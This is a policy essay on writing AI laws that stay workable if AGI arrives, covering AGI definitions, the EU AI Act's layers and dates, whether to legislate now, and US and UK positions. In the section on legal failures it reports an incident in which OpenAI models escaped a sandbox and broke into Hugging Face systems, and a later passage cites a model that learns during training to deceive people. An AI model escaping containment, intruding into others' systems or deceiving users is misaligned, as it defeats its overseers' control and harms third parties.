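# Writing laws for today's AI that still work if artificial general intelligence arrives

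## What a drafter needs to know about AI and about law

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set duties for the people and firms that build, sell or use AI systems. Most date from the 2020s. The best known is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026. In its overview page *AI Act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the law the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The law regulates AI mainly according to what a system is used for, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams.

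AI systems have become less specialised. A single model can now format contracts, build computer games and draft tax returns. Some developers of these models think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is close or already here. The systems covered by an AI law drafted today may therefore have changed a good deal by the time a court first applies it.

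### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

Narrow AI does one kind of task. The term describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. The usual example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reproduces a scale from researchers at Google DeepMind that places AlphaGo with the top one per cent of skilled people but still classes it as narrow, because it can only play Go. Less impressive software, such as a program that ranks job applications, is narrow in the same way.

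The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do many distinct tasks and that firms can build into many products. The model is the trained core, and the "system" is the finished product built around it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples. The definition doesn't compare models with people. A general-purpose model can fall well short of a person at most of what it does, so the term should not be confused with "artificial general intelligence".

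AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it by economic work in its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it by mental ability, and requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and reading, weights them equally, and tests models on tasks adapted from those psychologists give people. A score of 100% would be AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI by learning in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently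 as a person can.

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. It might do most paid office work from what it absorbed in training, and so satisfy OpenAI's charter, but learn new skills far more slowly than a person, and so fail ARC Prize's test. The definitions also measure AI against people, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ widely in ability, schooling and tools, and nobody has settled which tasks should count. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized OpenAI's wording in the Australian technology magazine Information Age because what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, institutions and whatever a society chooses to reward. A statute that borrowed the phrase would change in scope whenever those did. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes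 levels of generality, from mastery of several task domains, through most of them, to the whole range of human cognition. That seems closer to how the technology develops, but the drafter would still have to choose the level at which a law applies.

The dispute became practical on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize confirmed that figure, but for a setup in which the model could use memory features OpenAI had designed. Under the setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms, Astra scored 62.7%. ARC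 Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. If a law had imposed a duty on models scoring at least 80%, whether it applied to Astra would have depended on which setup the regulator had picked.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI made real money depend on the term AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports of December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, they added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technological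 progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. Two well-advised parties thus tried a profit threshold and then an expert panel, and seem to have kept neither, though one contract proves little and their reasons may have been purely commercial.

Experts also disagree about when AGI will come. *Appraising Regulatory Framework Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Under Digital Humanism* (Cheng and Gong, 2024) collects forecasts that range from an even chance by 2028 (Shane Legg of Google DeepMind) through 2030 or 2031 (Sam Altman of OpenAI) to several decades or more (the computer scientist Andrew Ng), which would put it around 2050 or later. These views date from 2024, and part of the spread must come from people meaning different things by AGI. The earliest date, 2028, is also the year the AI Act's last duties begin to apply. A drafter therefore cannot leave AGI to later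 lawmakers, or assume that it will arrive.

### The layers of law

An AI law usually consists of several texts. The highest is the statute, which a legislature passes and which binds everyone it covers. Statutes are slow to pass: the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) each made changes, and the final text appeared in July 2024.

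Secondary legislation is binding law that an executive body makes under a power in a statute. American agencies issue regulations, British ministers make statutory instruments, and in the EU the most relevant form is the delegated act, by which the Commission amends or supplements the non-essential parts of a law. Making secondary legislation usually takes months rather than years, and it binds as firmly as the statute so long as it stays within the power. For example, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where existing product-safety law already protects people well enough for some of the AI Act's duties to be cut back. This requirement appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

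Guidance is an authority's explanation of how it interprets the law. For example, the European Commission has published guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions and on what counts as an AI system. An authority can write and revise guidance quickly because no legislature has to vote. Guidance does not bind the courts, but many firms will read it before the statute, and some will read only the guidance.

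A code of practice is even further removed from the legislature. Companies, independent experts and civil society groups draft it with an authority, and each company decides whether to sign. The AI Act's code for general-purpose models took months to write. The Commission presents it as a practical way for model makers to comply with the Act.

Technical standards are specifications that standards bodies write. For the AI Act, these bodies are two European committees, CEN and CENELEC. Following a standard is voluntary, but some standards are "harmonised", which means that the Commission requested them and the EU's Official Journal lists them. A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. In effect, the engineers who write the standard can decide what a vague phrase in the statute means in day-to-day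 practice. Following the code of practice gives a firm no such presumption.

For the AI Act, the lower layers have not all been as quick as one would expect. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for technical standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised technical standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. That took almost three and a half years, a little longer than the Act itself took from proposal to publication. Lawmakers gave the lack of these voluntary standards as one reason for postponing the Act's binding duties on high-risk systems.

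### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, and most fall into a residual group with no special duties. After the Commission's first proposal, lawmakers added a separate part for general-purpose models, based on what a model can do. The dates below include the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

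| Part of the Act | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk systems | Listed uses, such as CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems | AI in products that already have their own safety law | 2 August 2028 |
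| Transparency | Telling people that they face AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026; for some content generators already on sale by then, the duty to mark their output applies from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models that firms build into many products | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The Act's heaviest duties, which cover high-risk systems, have therefore not yet applied to anyone. The Act offers a good deal of evidence on how lawmakers adapt a text, but almost none so far on whether these duties protect people.

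### Three ways a law fails when technology changes

A law can fail because it no longer covers a technology, puts it in the wrong category, or imposes a duty that no longer makes sense. These failures have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

A law can miss harm that occurs at a stage its drafter left out. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a firm puts a system or model on the market. That is sensible for software that sorts CVs, because it rejects no applicants before it is sold. But Axios describes an incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the model in such a case is not yet on the market, the exclusion on its face puts the event outside the Act, leaving it to other law, such as the law on hacking.

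Putting a system in the wrong category is a harder failure to notice, because the law still applies and seems to be working. The AI Act decides whether many systems are high-risk by their "intended purpose", which it defines as the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that sells CV-sorting software has a high-risk product. If a recruiter instead pastes two hundred applications into a general office assistant and asks for the best ten, the applicants face the same risk, but the assistant's maker never mentioned hiring. The Act partly addresses this, because a firm that repurposes a system for a high-risk use can become subject to the provider's duties, but that only helps if the recruiter realises this has happened.

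A legal duty stops making sense when the facts it assumes no longer hold, even if the law covers the right thing and classifies it correctly. High-risk systems have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and a "substantial modification" afterwards can call for a new one. Whether a change meets that definition depends on whether the provider foresaw or planned it in the first assessment, which assumes a product that changes little. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but a system with that ability would change every working day. Under a strict reading, it would constantly need reassessment, unless the provider could declare at the outset that all later learning was planned, in which case it would never need it.

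### Certainty, simplicity and two approaches to change

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. Legal simplicity is how easily an ordinary person can find, read and apply the law that concerns them. The two often go together, but the AI Act's article on dates, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, is certain without being simple. Suppose a job applicant wants to know when the high-risk duties start to apply to CV-sorting software. She reads that the Act applies from 2 August 2026, which is the wrong answer. The right one is in the exceptions, under which certain sections of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under "Article 6(2) and Annex III". She then has to look up that annex to learn that recruitment is on the list. A lawyer can work out the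 date with certainty. By contrast, a sentence such as "employers must use hiring software fairly" is simple but uncertain, because anyone can read it but neither employer nor applicant can be sure what it demands.

Drafters who expect the technology to change have two broad strategies. One is to write a future-proof law, which is meant to stay valid without amendment, usually through broad wording. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, for example, covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An AGI on sale in Europe would almost certainly fall within it. Broad wording is thus a fair defence against loss of coverage. It does much less to prevent the other two failures, because a system can fit the definition and still land in the wrong category or under a duty that no longer makes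 sense.

An adaptive law contains its own procedures for being changed, such as a power to adopt delegated acts or an obligation to review the text by a certain date. These procedures can be used to fix categories and duties as well as definitions, but they leave the law somewhat less certain in the meantime. Until the Commission adopts the delegated acts due by August 2027, a manufacturer that builds AI into its products cannot know which of the AI Act's duties it will be exempt from, although it must be ready to comply with the rest a year after that deadline.

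## Deciding whether to legislate now

Before choosing between a future-proof law and an adaptive one, a legislature has to decide whether to pass a law at all. Some lawyers think it shouldn't, at least for AI in general. Others want a law today that imposes no duties until some later event, such as a rise in unemployment. The legislature can therefore rely on existing law, wait, pass a dormant law, or legislate now with revision built in.

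### The four options

Relying on existing law means treating an AI harm like any other harm. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, defend this option for the United States, where judges have developed much of the law on injury and defamation case by case. If a chatbot tells its users that a named person is a fraudster, liability for defamation depends on whether somebody was at fault in releasing the statement, not on whether a human typed it. If an autonomous machine injures a passer-by, courts consider whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether the operator took care. Dickinson and Frazier think a general standard such as "reasonableness" handles new facts better than a statute full of definitions, and that lawsuits reveal failures nobody could have predicted.

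Negligence law is a weak point because it normally makes people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. The developer of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can say that nobody could have foreseen the unusual chain of steps that led to an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers should bear the consequences because they chose to build opaque systems, often putting accuracy ahead of predictability. It proposes that US courts relax the foreseeability test in favour of injured people, chiefly when deciding whether the developer owed them a duty. Courts may not agree. Lawsuits also work badly against harm spread thinly over millions of people, because each one needs a victim who can prove a loss.

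A legislature that chooses to wait keeps existing law in force for now and intends to legislate once the effects of AI are clearer. "The best policy emerges from learned experience," Dickinson and Frazier write, though they would accept narrow, temporary statutes for risks that courts turn out not to handle. In the meantime, the legislature would pay for studies and expert staff, because if it does nothing, it may know little more in five years than it does now.

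A dormant law is one that a legislature passes now but that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes branching statutes of this kind. For example, one set of measures, such as extra unemployment benefit, would start if AI destroys jobs, and a different set would start if it creates them. He argues that politicians wouldn't need to guess which forecast is right, and that AI companies would know their duties in advance. Several companies have already promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain abilities, but Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide which safeguards are enough. But his approach requires legislators to imagine each future well enough to write rules for it, and to choose conditions that somebody can measure.

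Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, prefers a law that applies now and that legislators revise as they learn. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, replies to the economist Mario Draghi, who had called for a pause in the Act. Schrepel thinks a pause only postpones design flaws. He also considers a future-proof AI Act an illusion, since its drafters had to add the part on general-purpose models in response to ChatGPT. He wants the law to require data collection on its own effects and to set thresholds, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small firms, beyond which legislators would revise it. They would still have to write the new duties at that point, whereas under Skladany's scheme the duties are written in advance.

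### Why the timing is hard

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of the problem in 1980. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* reproduces a short version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes a longer one, which says that people can still control a technology in its early stages but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

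*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains how a technology becomes hard to change. The benefits of a new product tend to be immediate and go to particular buyers and sellers, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. People therefore adopt the product before its harms show, and the firms and users who depend on it then resist restrictions. An employer that has closed its recruitment office because software now sorts the CVs has a strong reason to oppose a law against such software.

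The same article shows that the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. American regulators began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Late control can work, but many people died before it did. It has worked best where the risk ran through familiar physical processes, such as smoke. The article's list of harder cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which fairly describes general-purpose AI. By the article's standard, catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

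Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options available and preferring decisions that people can correct. Genus and Stirling complain that many scholars cite the dilemma and neglect these remedies. A drafter who applied them would ask how easily a legislature could undo a law, as well as whether the law is right. The drafter would also have reason to worry if most firms came to depend on two or three AI models, because a regulator could then hardly restrict one without disrupting everybody who uses it.

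The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law, and it would exist even if legislators knew exactly what a technology would do. Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, set it out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argues that technology is accelerating while law is, if anything, slowing down, so some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. Marchant counts the courts among the slow institutions, which weakens the hope that judges will keep up where legislatures can't. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) names two remedies, faster regulation and slower technology. It concentrates on faster regulation, which is more clearly within lawmakers' control, but argues that they should also consider an emergency brake on the development or release of highly capable AI.

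### The case for restraint and the reply

Dickinson and Frazier argue against early statutes largely on the grounds that bad ones are hard to remove. Firms reorganise around a statute, and the people who administer compliance acquire an interest in keeping it. Mistakes made in a large market can also spread to others. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national one and spread potentially toxic flame retardants through American homes before anyone understood the health effects. Requiring audits and reports achieves little if nobody in government can evaluate them. They argue that broad wording doesn't solve the problem either. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but courts have still struggled to apply it to AI.

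Colorado's experience only partly supports this argument. In May 2024 the state enacted a law that required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, then delayed it until at least June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on notices, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said removed important safety and testing requirements. The original duties had never applied. The first law looks premature, as Dickinson and Frazier would predict, but it can't have been very hard to change if the legislature replaced it within two years. The EU also postponed its high-risk duties before they applied to anyone. Perhaps a statute becomes hard to change only once firms have spent money complying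 with it. If so, legislators can correct an early law fairly easily before its duties begin, but they can also weaken it easily.

The stronger reply is that waiting also creates habits and interests. Skladany fears that an unregulated technology will enrich people who can then capture later regulators, and the UCLA article describes much the same process for polluting industries. Dickinson and Frazier discuss the constituencies that form around statutes but say little about those that form around unregulated products. A legislature would find it much harder to undo an industry's dependence on a product than to repeal a statute, so the argument from stickiness seems to favour early action at least as often as delay.

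If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want sunset clauses, compulsory reviews and "sunrise" clauses, which keep a law dormant until, for example, an agency has the expertise to enforce it. Skladany's condition depends instead on what AI does. A statute that required both conditions could stay dormant while AI was causing harm because the agency had not hired enough staff.

### How long a law takes

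The AI Act took 40 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The main high-risk duties start in December 2027, 80 months after the proposal, and the postponement of July 2026 accounts for 16 of those months. At the same pace, a law proposed in December 2026 would enter into force in April 2030, and its main duties would start in August 2033.

One advantage of the EU AI Act's slow passage was that lawmakers could still add rules for general-purpose AI models when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 19 months after the Act was proposed. If the Act had passed within 18 months, they would have had to amend it almost immediately. The timing was partly luck, since a system released in 2025 would have missed the negotiations.

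One law is a small sample, and a short statute on a single subject could pass much faster. But the AI Act suggests that a legislature that waits for clear evidence of harm will then need years more to legislate.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose a parliament is considering duties for general systems, meaning AI that can do most kinds of office work. The numbers here are invented and share a common unit, such as billions of euros. Waiting costs nothing unless general systems arrive before a law passed in the ordinary way could apply, in which case the harm is 60. Acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm completely. A dormant law costs 3 to write and maintain, and reduces the harm to 20. The table below has no row for existing law, which stays in force under every option, so the 60 is the harm that courts fail to prevent.

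If *p* is the probability that general systems arrive first, the expected loss is 60*p* for waiting, 3 + 20*p* for the dormant law, and 10 for acting now.

| Chance that general systems arrive first | Wait | Dormant law | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 20% | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 13 | 10 |

Waiting and the dormant law cost the same when 60*p* = 3 + 20*p*, which gives *p* = 7.5%. The dormant law and acting now cost the same when 3 + 20*p* = 10, which gives *p* = 35%. Waiting is best below 7.5%, the dormant law from 7.5% to 35%, and acting now above 35%. On these figures, legislators who put the chance at 10% and 30% should both vote for the dormant law.

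The probability is the hardest input to estimate. For a parliament that starts now and moves at the AI Act's pace, it is the chance that general systems arrive before about August 2033. A legislator who relied on the earliest of the AGI forecasts that Cheng and Gong collected would put that chance well above 35%, while one who relied on the latest might put it below 7.5%.

The costs are guesses too. If the harm were three times as large, with and without the dormant law, both thresholds would fall by two-thirds, to 2.5% and about 12%. The case for the dormant law also depends heavily on the condition that triggers it. If that condition is so poorly chosen that more than 42 of the 60 units of harm remain, the dormant law is never the best option. Waiting is then best below a probability of about 17%, and acting now is best above it.

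The example also overstates the case for acting now, because it assumes that a law written today would work perfectly on systems that nobody has seen. If the law still allowed harm of 10, acting now would beat the dormant law only if the chance of AGI were above 70%. If it allowed harm of more than 13, acting now would never be better. These figures illustrate Dickinson and Frazier's objection. But the example also understates the case for acting now, because it leaves out any immediate benefit. If the law also prevented harm worth 8 from today's AI, its net cost would be 2, less than the dormant law's, and it would beat waiting if the chance of AGI were above about 3%. Whether a bill addresses a present harm as well as a future one may therefore matter more than the date of AGI.

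### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The main federal dispute is over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Broadband Breakfast traces the administration's attempts to pre-empt state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws. None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can pre-empt state law without one.

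Congress has been more cautious. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A House proposal cut the period to three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers only developers of very large models and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, instead proposed a "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in place. She may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, and Democrats will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

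Pre-emption changes the case for waiting, because a federal law that blocks state laws without imposing equivalent duties makes even the states that want to act now wait. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year block on those grounds, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that differing state definitions of AI products create uncertainty for companies, and that small firms suffer most. Neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

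The administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but creates no new law, names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). An executive order issued the same day told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for companies: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

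Meanwhile, a trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, gives more than 1,200 bills and almost 150 laws, presumably because the two counts use different definitions of an AI bill. California and New York now require large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two laws as the beginning of a de facto national standard. Federal inaction has left two states to write rules for the whole country, much as Dickinson and Frazier feared. In November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to address national and international risks and leave states free to regulate AI in the fields they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National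 AI Framework*.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and the government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). On 30 November he called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

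Members of Parliament have asked for more than voluntary requests to companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published twelve days before Burnham's statement, lists the gaps in British law. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models, require companies to report incidents, or stop a dangerous system. For now, the institute can examine a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

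## Choosing what the law applies to

If Britain gives the AI Security Institute a legal right to examine unreleased models, Parliament will have to decide which models or companies the right covers. Every AI law involves a similar choice. It can apply to a use of AI, a system, a model, the company that develops models, or an effect on people. The table gives an invented example of each kind of rule.

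| The law attaches to | Invented example | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| A use | Lenders who use AI to refuse a loan must give reasons | The lender |
| A system | CV-sorting software must pass a check before sale | The maker of the software |
| A model | Developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before release | The developer, for that model |
| A company | A firm that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research must report its safety practices | The company, for all its work |
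| An effect | Anyone who unlawfully discriminates must compensate the victim, whatever tool they used | Whoever caused the harm |

Most laws combine several of these. The AI Act, for example, attaches to uses, systems and models.

### Uses and systems

The argument for regulating uses of AI is that the danger depends on the use. A program that recognises faces can sort holiday photographs or help the police pick a protester out of a crowd. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, calls this approach "context-specific" and finds it in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. He prefers it to the EU's "horizontal" approach, under which every high-risk system must meet the same requirements, from data quality to human oversight. Park thinks an autonomous machine mainly needs to be safe, while software that allocates loans needs to be fair and explainable.

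A use-based law applies to the bank, employer or hospital that uses AI to make a decision, wherever it bought the software. But it doesn't cover dangers that arise before anybody uses the AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a model that develops, during training, a tendency to deceive people. Its users could hardly detect this and might be the ones deceived. Legislators also have to list the risky uses in advance, which becomes harder as models become capable of new ones.

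Such a law can also cover too much. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a social media platform's algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement, so an employer who posted one might have had to write both documents. A judge could have rejected that reading as absurd, but employers would have had to rely on a judge to do so. The bill's drafting was partly to blame. The AI Act also lists recruitment, but it exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, though employers would still have to work out whether the exemption applied to them.

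Regulating systems means treating AI as a product, like a lift or a toy. Inspectors can examine the product before anybody buys it, and the duties fall on the maker, who understands it best. A maker can only test a product against some purpose, which is why the AI Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose. Product regulation works well for software with a single job, but a general assistant has no single purpose to test against.

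### One assistant in a school, a clinic and a bank

Suppose a company sells an office assistant for drafting, summarising and answering questions. A school, a clinic and a bank each buy it.

| Buyer | Ordinary request | Request in a high-risk area |
|---|---|---|
| School | Draft a reading list | Mark forty exam scripts |
| Clinic | Shorten a referral letter | Suggest a diagnosis from a patient's notes |
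| Bank | Answer a complaint | Rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay |

Exam scoring and credit scoring are on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Software its maker sells for diagnosis can count as a medical device, and AI in medical devices can be high-risk through product-safety law. Buyers in education, lending and medicine can therefore switch from an ordinary use to a high-risk one within a minute, without installing anything.

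Whether an assistant is high-risk under the Act depends on how the provider describes its purpose. If the provider describes only office work, the assistant isn't high-risk when the provider releases it. If the provider advertises it for marking, diagnosis and lending, the assistant must meet the high-risk requirements for each purpose. A cautious provider would forbid all three in the instructions. Marking would then not be an intended purpose, even if the provider's own records showed thousands of teachers using the assistant for it every day. The Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse only if their systems are already high-risk.

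The rule that a firm can take on the provider's duties by repurposing a system closes the gap in theory. In practice, the school would have to document training data it has never seen and assess a product that the vendor may update next week. The bank might manage this, since banks already employ people to check their credit models. Nobody at the school even decides to repurpose the system, because it happens when a teacher asks the system to mark a pile of exam scripts.

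Park proposes instead to drop the category of general-purpose models and divide an AI system's life into learning and deployment for particular tasks, with different aims for each kind of task. For the bank's ranking the aims would be fairness and explainability, and for the clinic's diagnosis presumably accuracy, robustness and privacy. This suits the assistant better, because the rules wouldn't depend on what its sales brochure says. But the school would still need somebody to tell it how accurately the assistant marks, and usually only the maker can find out.

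### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

In its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission consistently used an AI system's purpose to decide which rules applied. Mahler (2022), in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, noted that the proposal directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI. He thought lawmakers should regulate narrow AI first, because nobody knew whether AGI was feasible.

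Others objected to the draft early, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. In the public consultation of August 2021, the Future of Life Institute (the advocacy group Uuk works for) and other organisations warned that the draft did not deal with models that cut across its high-risk categories. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed handling it separately from other AI systems. Late that year, at about the time ChatGPT came out, the member states agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed tiered duties for "foundation models", large models on which firms can build many products.

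By then France had become a critic. *Is the EU AI Act future proof?* (Defossez and Napier, 2026) describes how France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation through codes of conduct because they feared that strict rules would hold back companies such as Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. The deal of December 2023 kept the tiers but softened them. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, except that providers of open-source models have only the last two duties. The most capable models, whose failures could spread through society, are classed as having "systemic risk". Their providers have all of these duties, even if the models are open source, and must also test the models for dangers, report serious incidents and protect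 the models against theft and attack.

Schrepel concludes from this history that broad wording can't fix a law whose basic design is wrong. The 2021 draft defined AI broadly enough to include ChatGPT, but it sorted systems by purpose. A single model can write a poem and then suggest a diagnosis, so no interpretation could have made the categories fit. Lawmakers had to rebuild part of the Act, and he thinks they could do so only because they hadn't yet adopted it. Uuk argues that ChatGPT made a known gap "politically impossible to ignore", and that the EU's institutions then adapted as they should. He rejects the common story that it took the negotiators by surprise.

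The dates support Uuk about the surprise, since the consultation warnings came fifteen months before ChatGPT. He has a stake in the matter, because his institute gave one of those warnings and he helped to shape the provisions, but the order of events doesn't depend on his opinion. Schrepel has the better case on luck. Everything Uuk describes up to December 2023 happened while the Act was a draft that negotiators were free to rewrite. Adding duties for models to an adopted Act would have been harder. The amendment of July 2026 succeeded, but it mainly postponed or reduced duties, so the firms concerned had little reason to resist it. Powerful companies would have opposed new duties more strongly.

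Uuk's best evidence that the Act can adapt after adoption is the code of practice, which lets the Commission's AI Office update what it expects of model providers without amending the Act. But a code can only elaborate duties that the Act already contains, so it could not have added a part on models to the 2021 draft.

### Systems that change after sale

Defossez and Napier argue that the adopted Act has a similar flaw, because it fixes a system's risk category when the system goes on sale, but advanced AI changes as people use it. Their example is a customer service chatbot that starts as a minimal-risk product. Six months later it analyses customers' feelings, flags difficult people, decides whom to serve first and reads sensitive data from other systems. They think it has almost certainly become high-risk by then, and that nothing in the Act automatically reclassifies it.

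The example is weaker than it looks. The high-risk list covers particular areas, such as education, employment, credit and public benefits. A chatbot that ranks a shop's customers probably isn't covered, though the same chatbot in a benefits office could be. The change also usually needs human help. A chatbot that can't store new long-term memories gains new functions when somebody installs an update or connects a customer database, and a law can attach a duty to that decision. The argument would be much stronger for a system that learned on the job.

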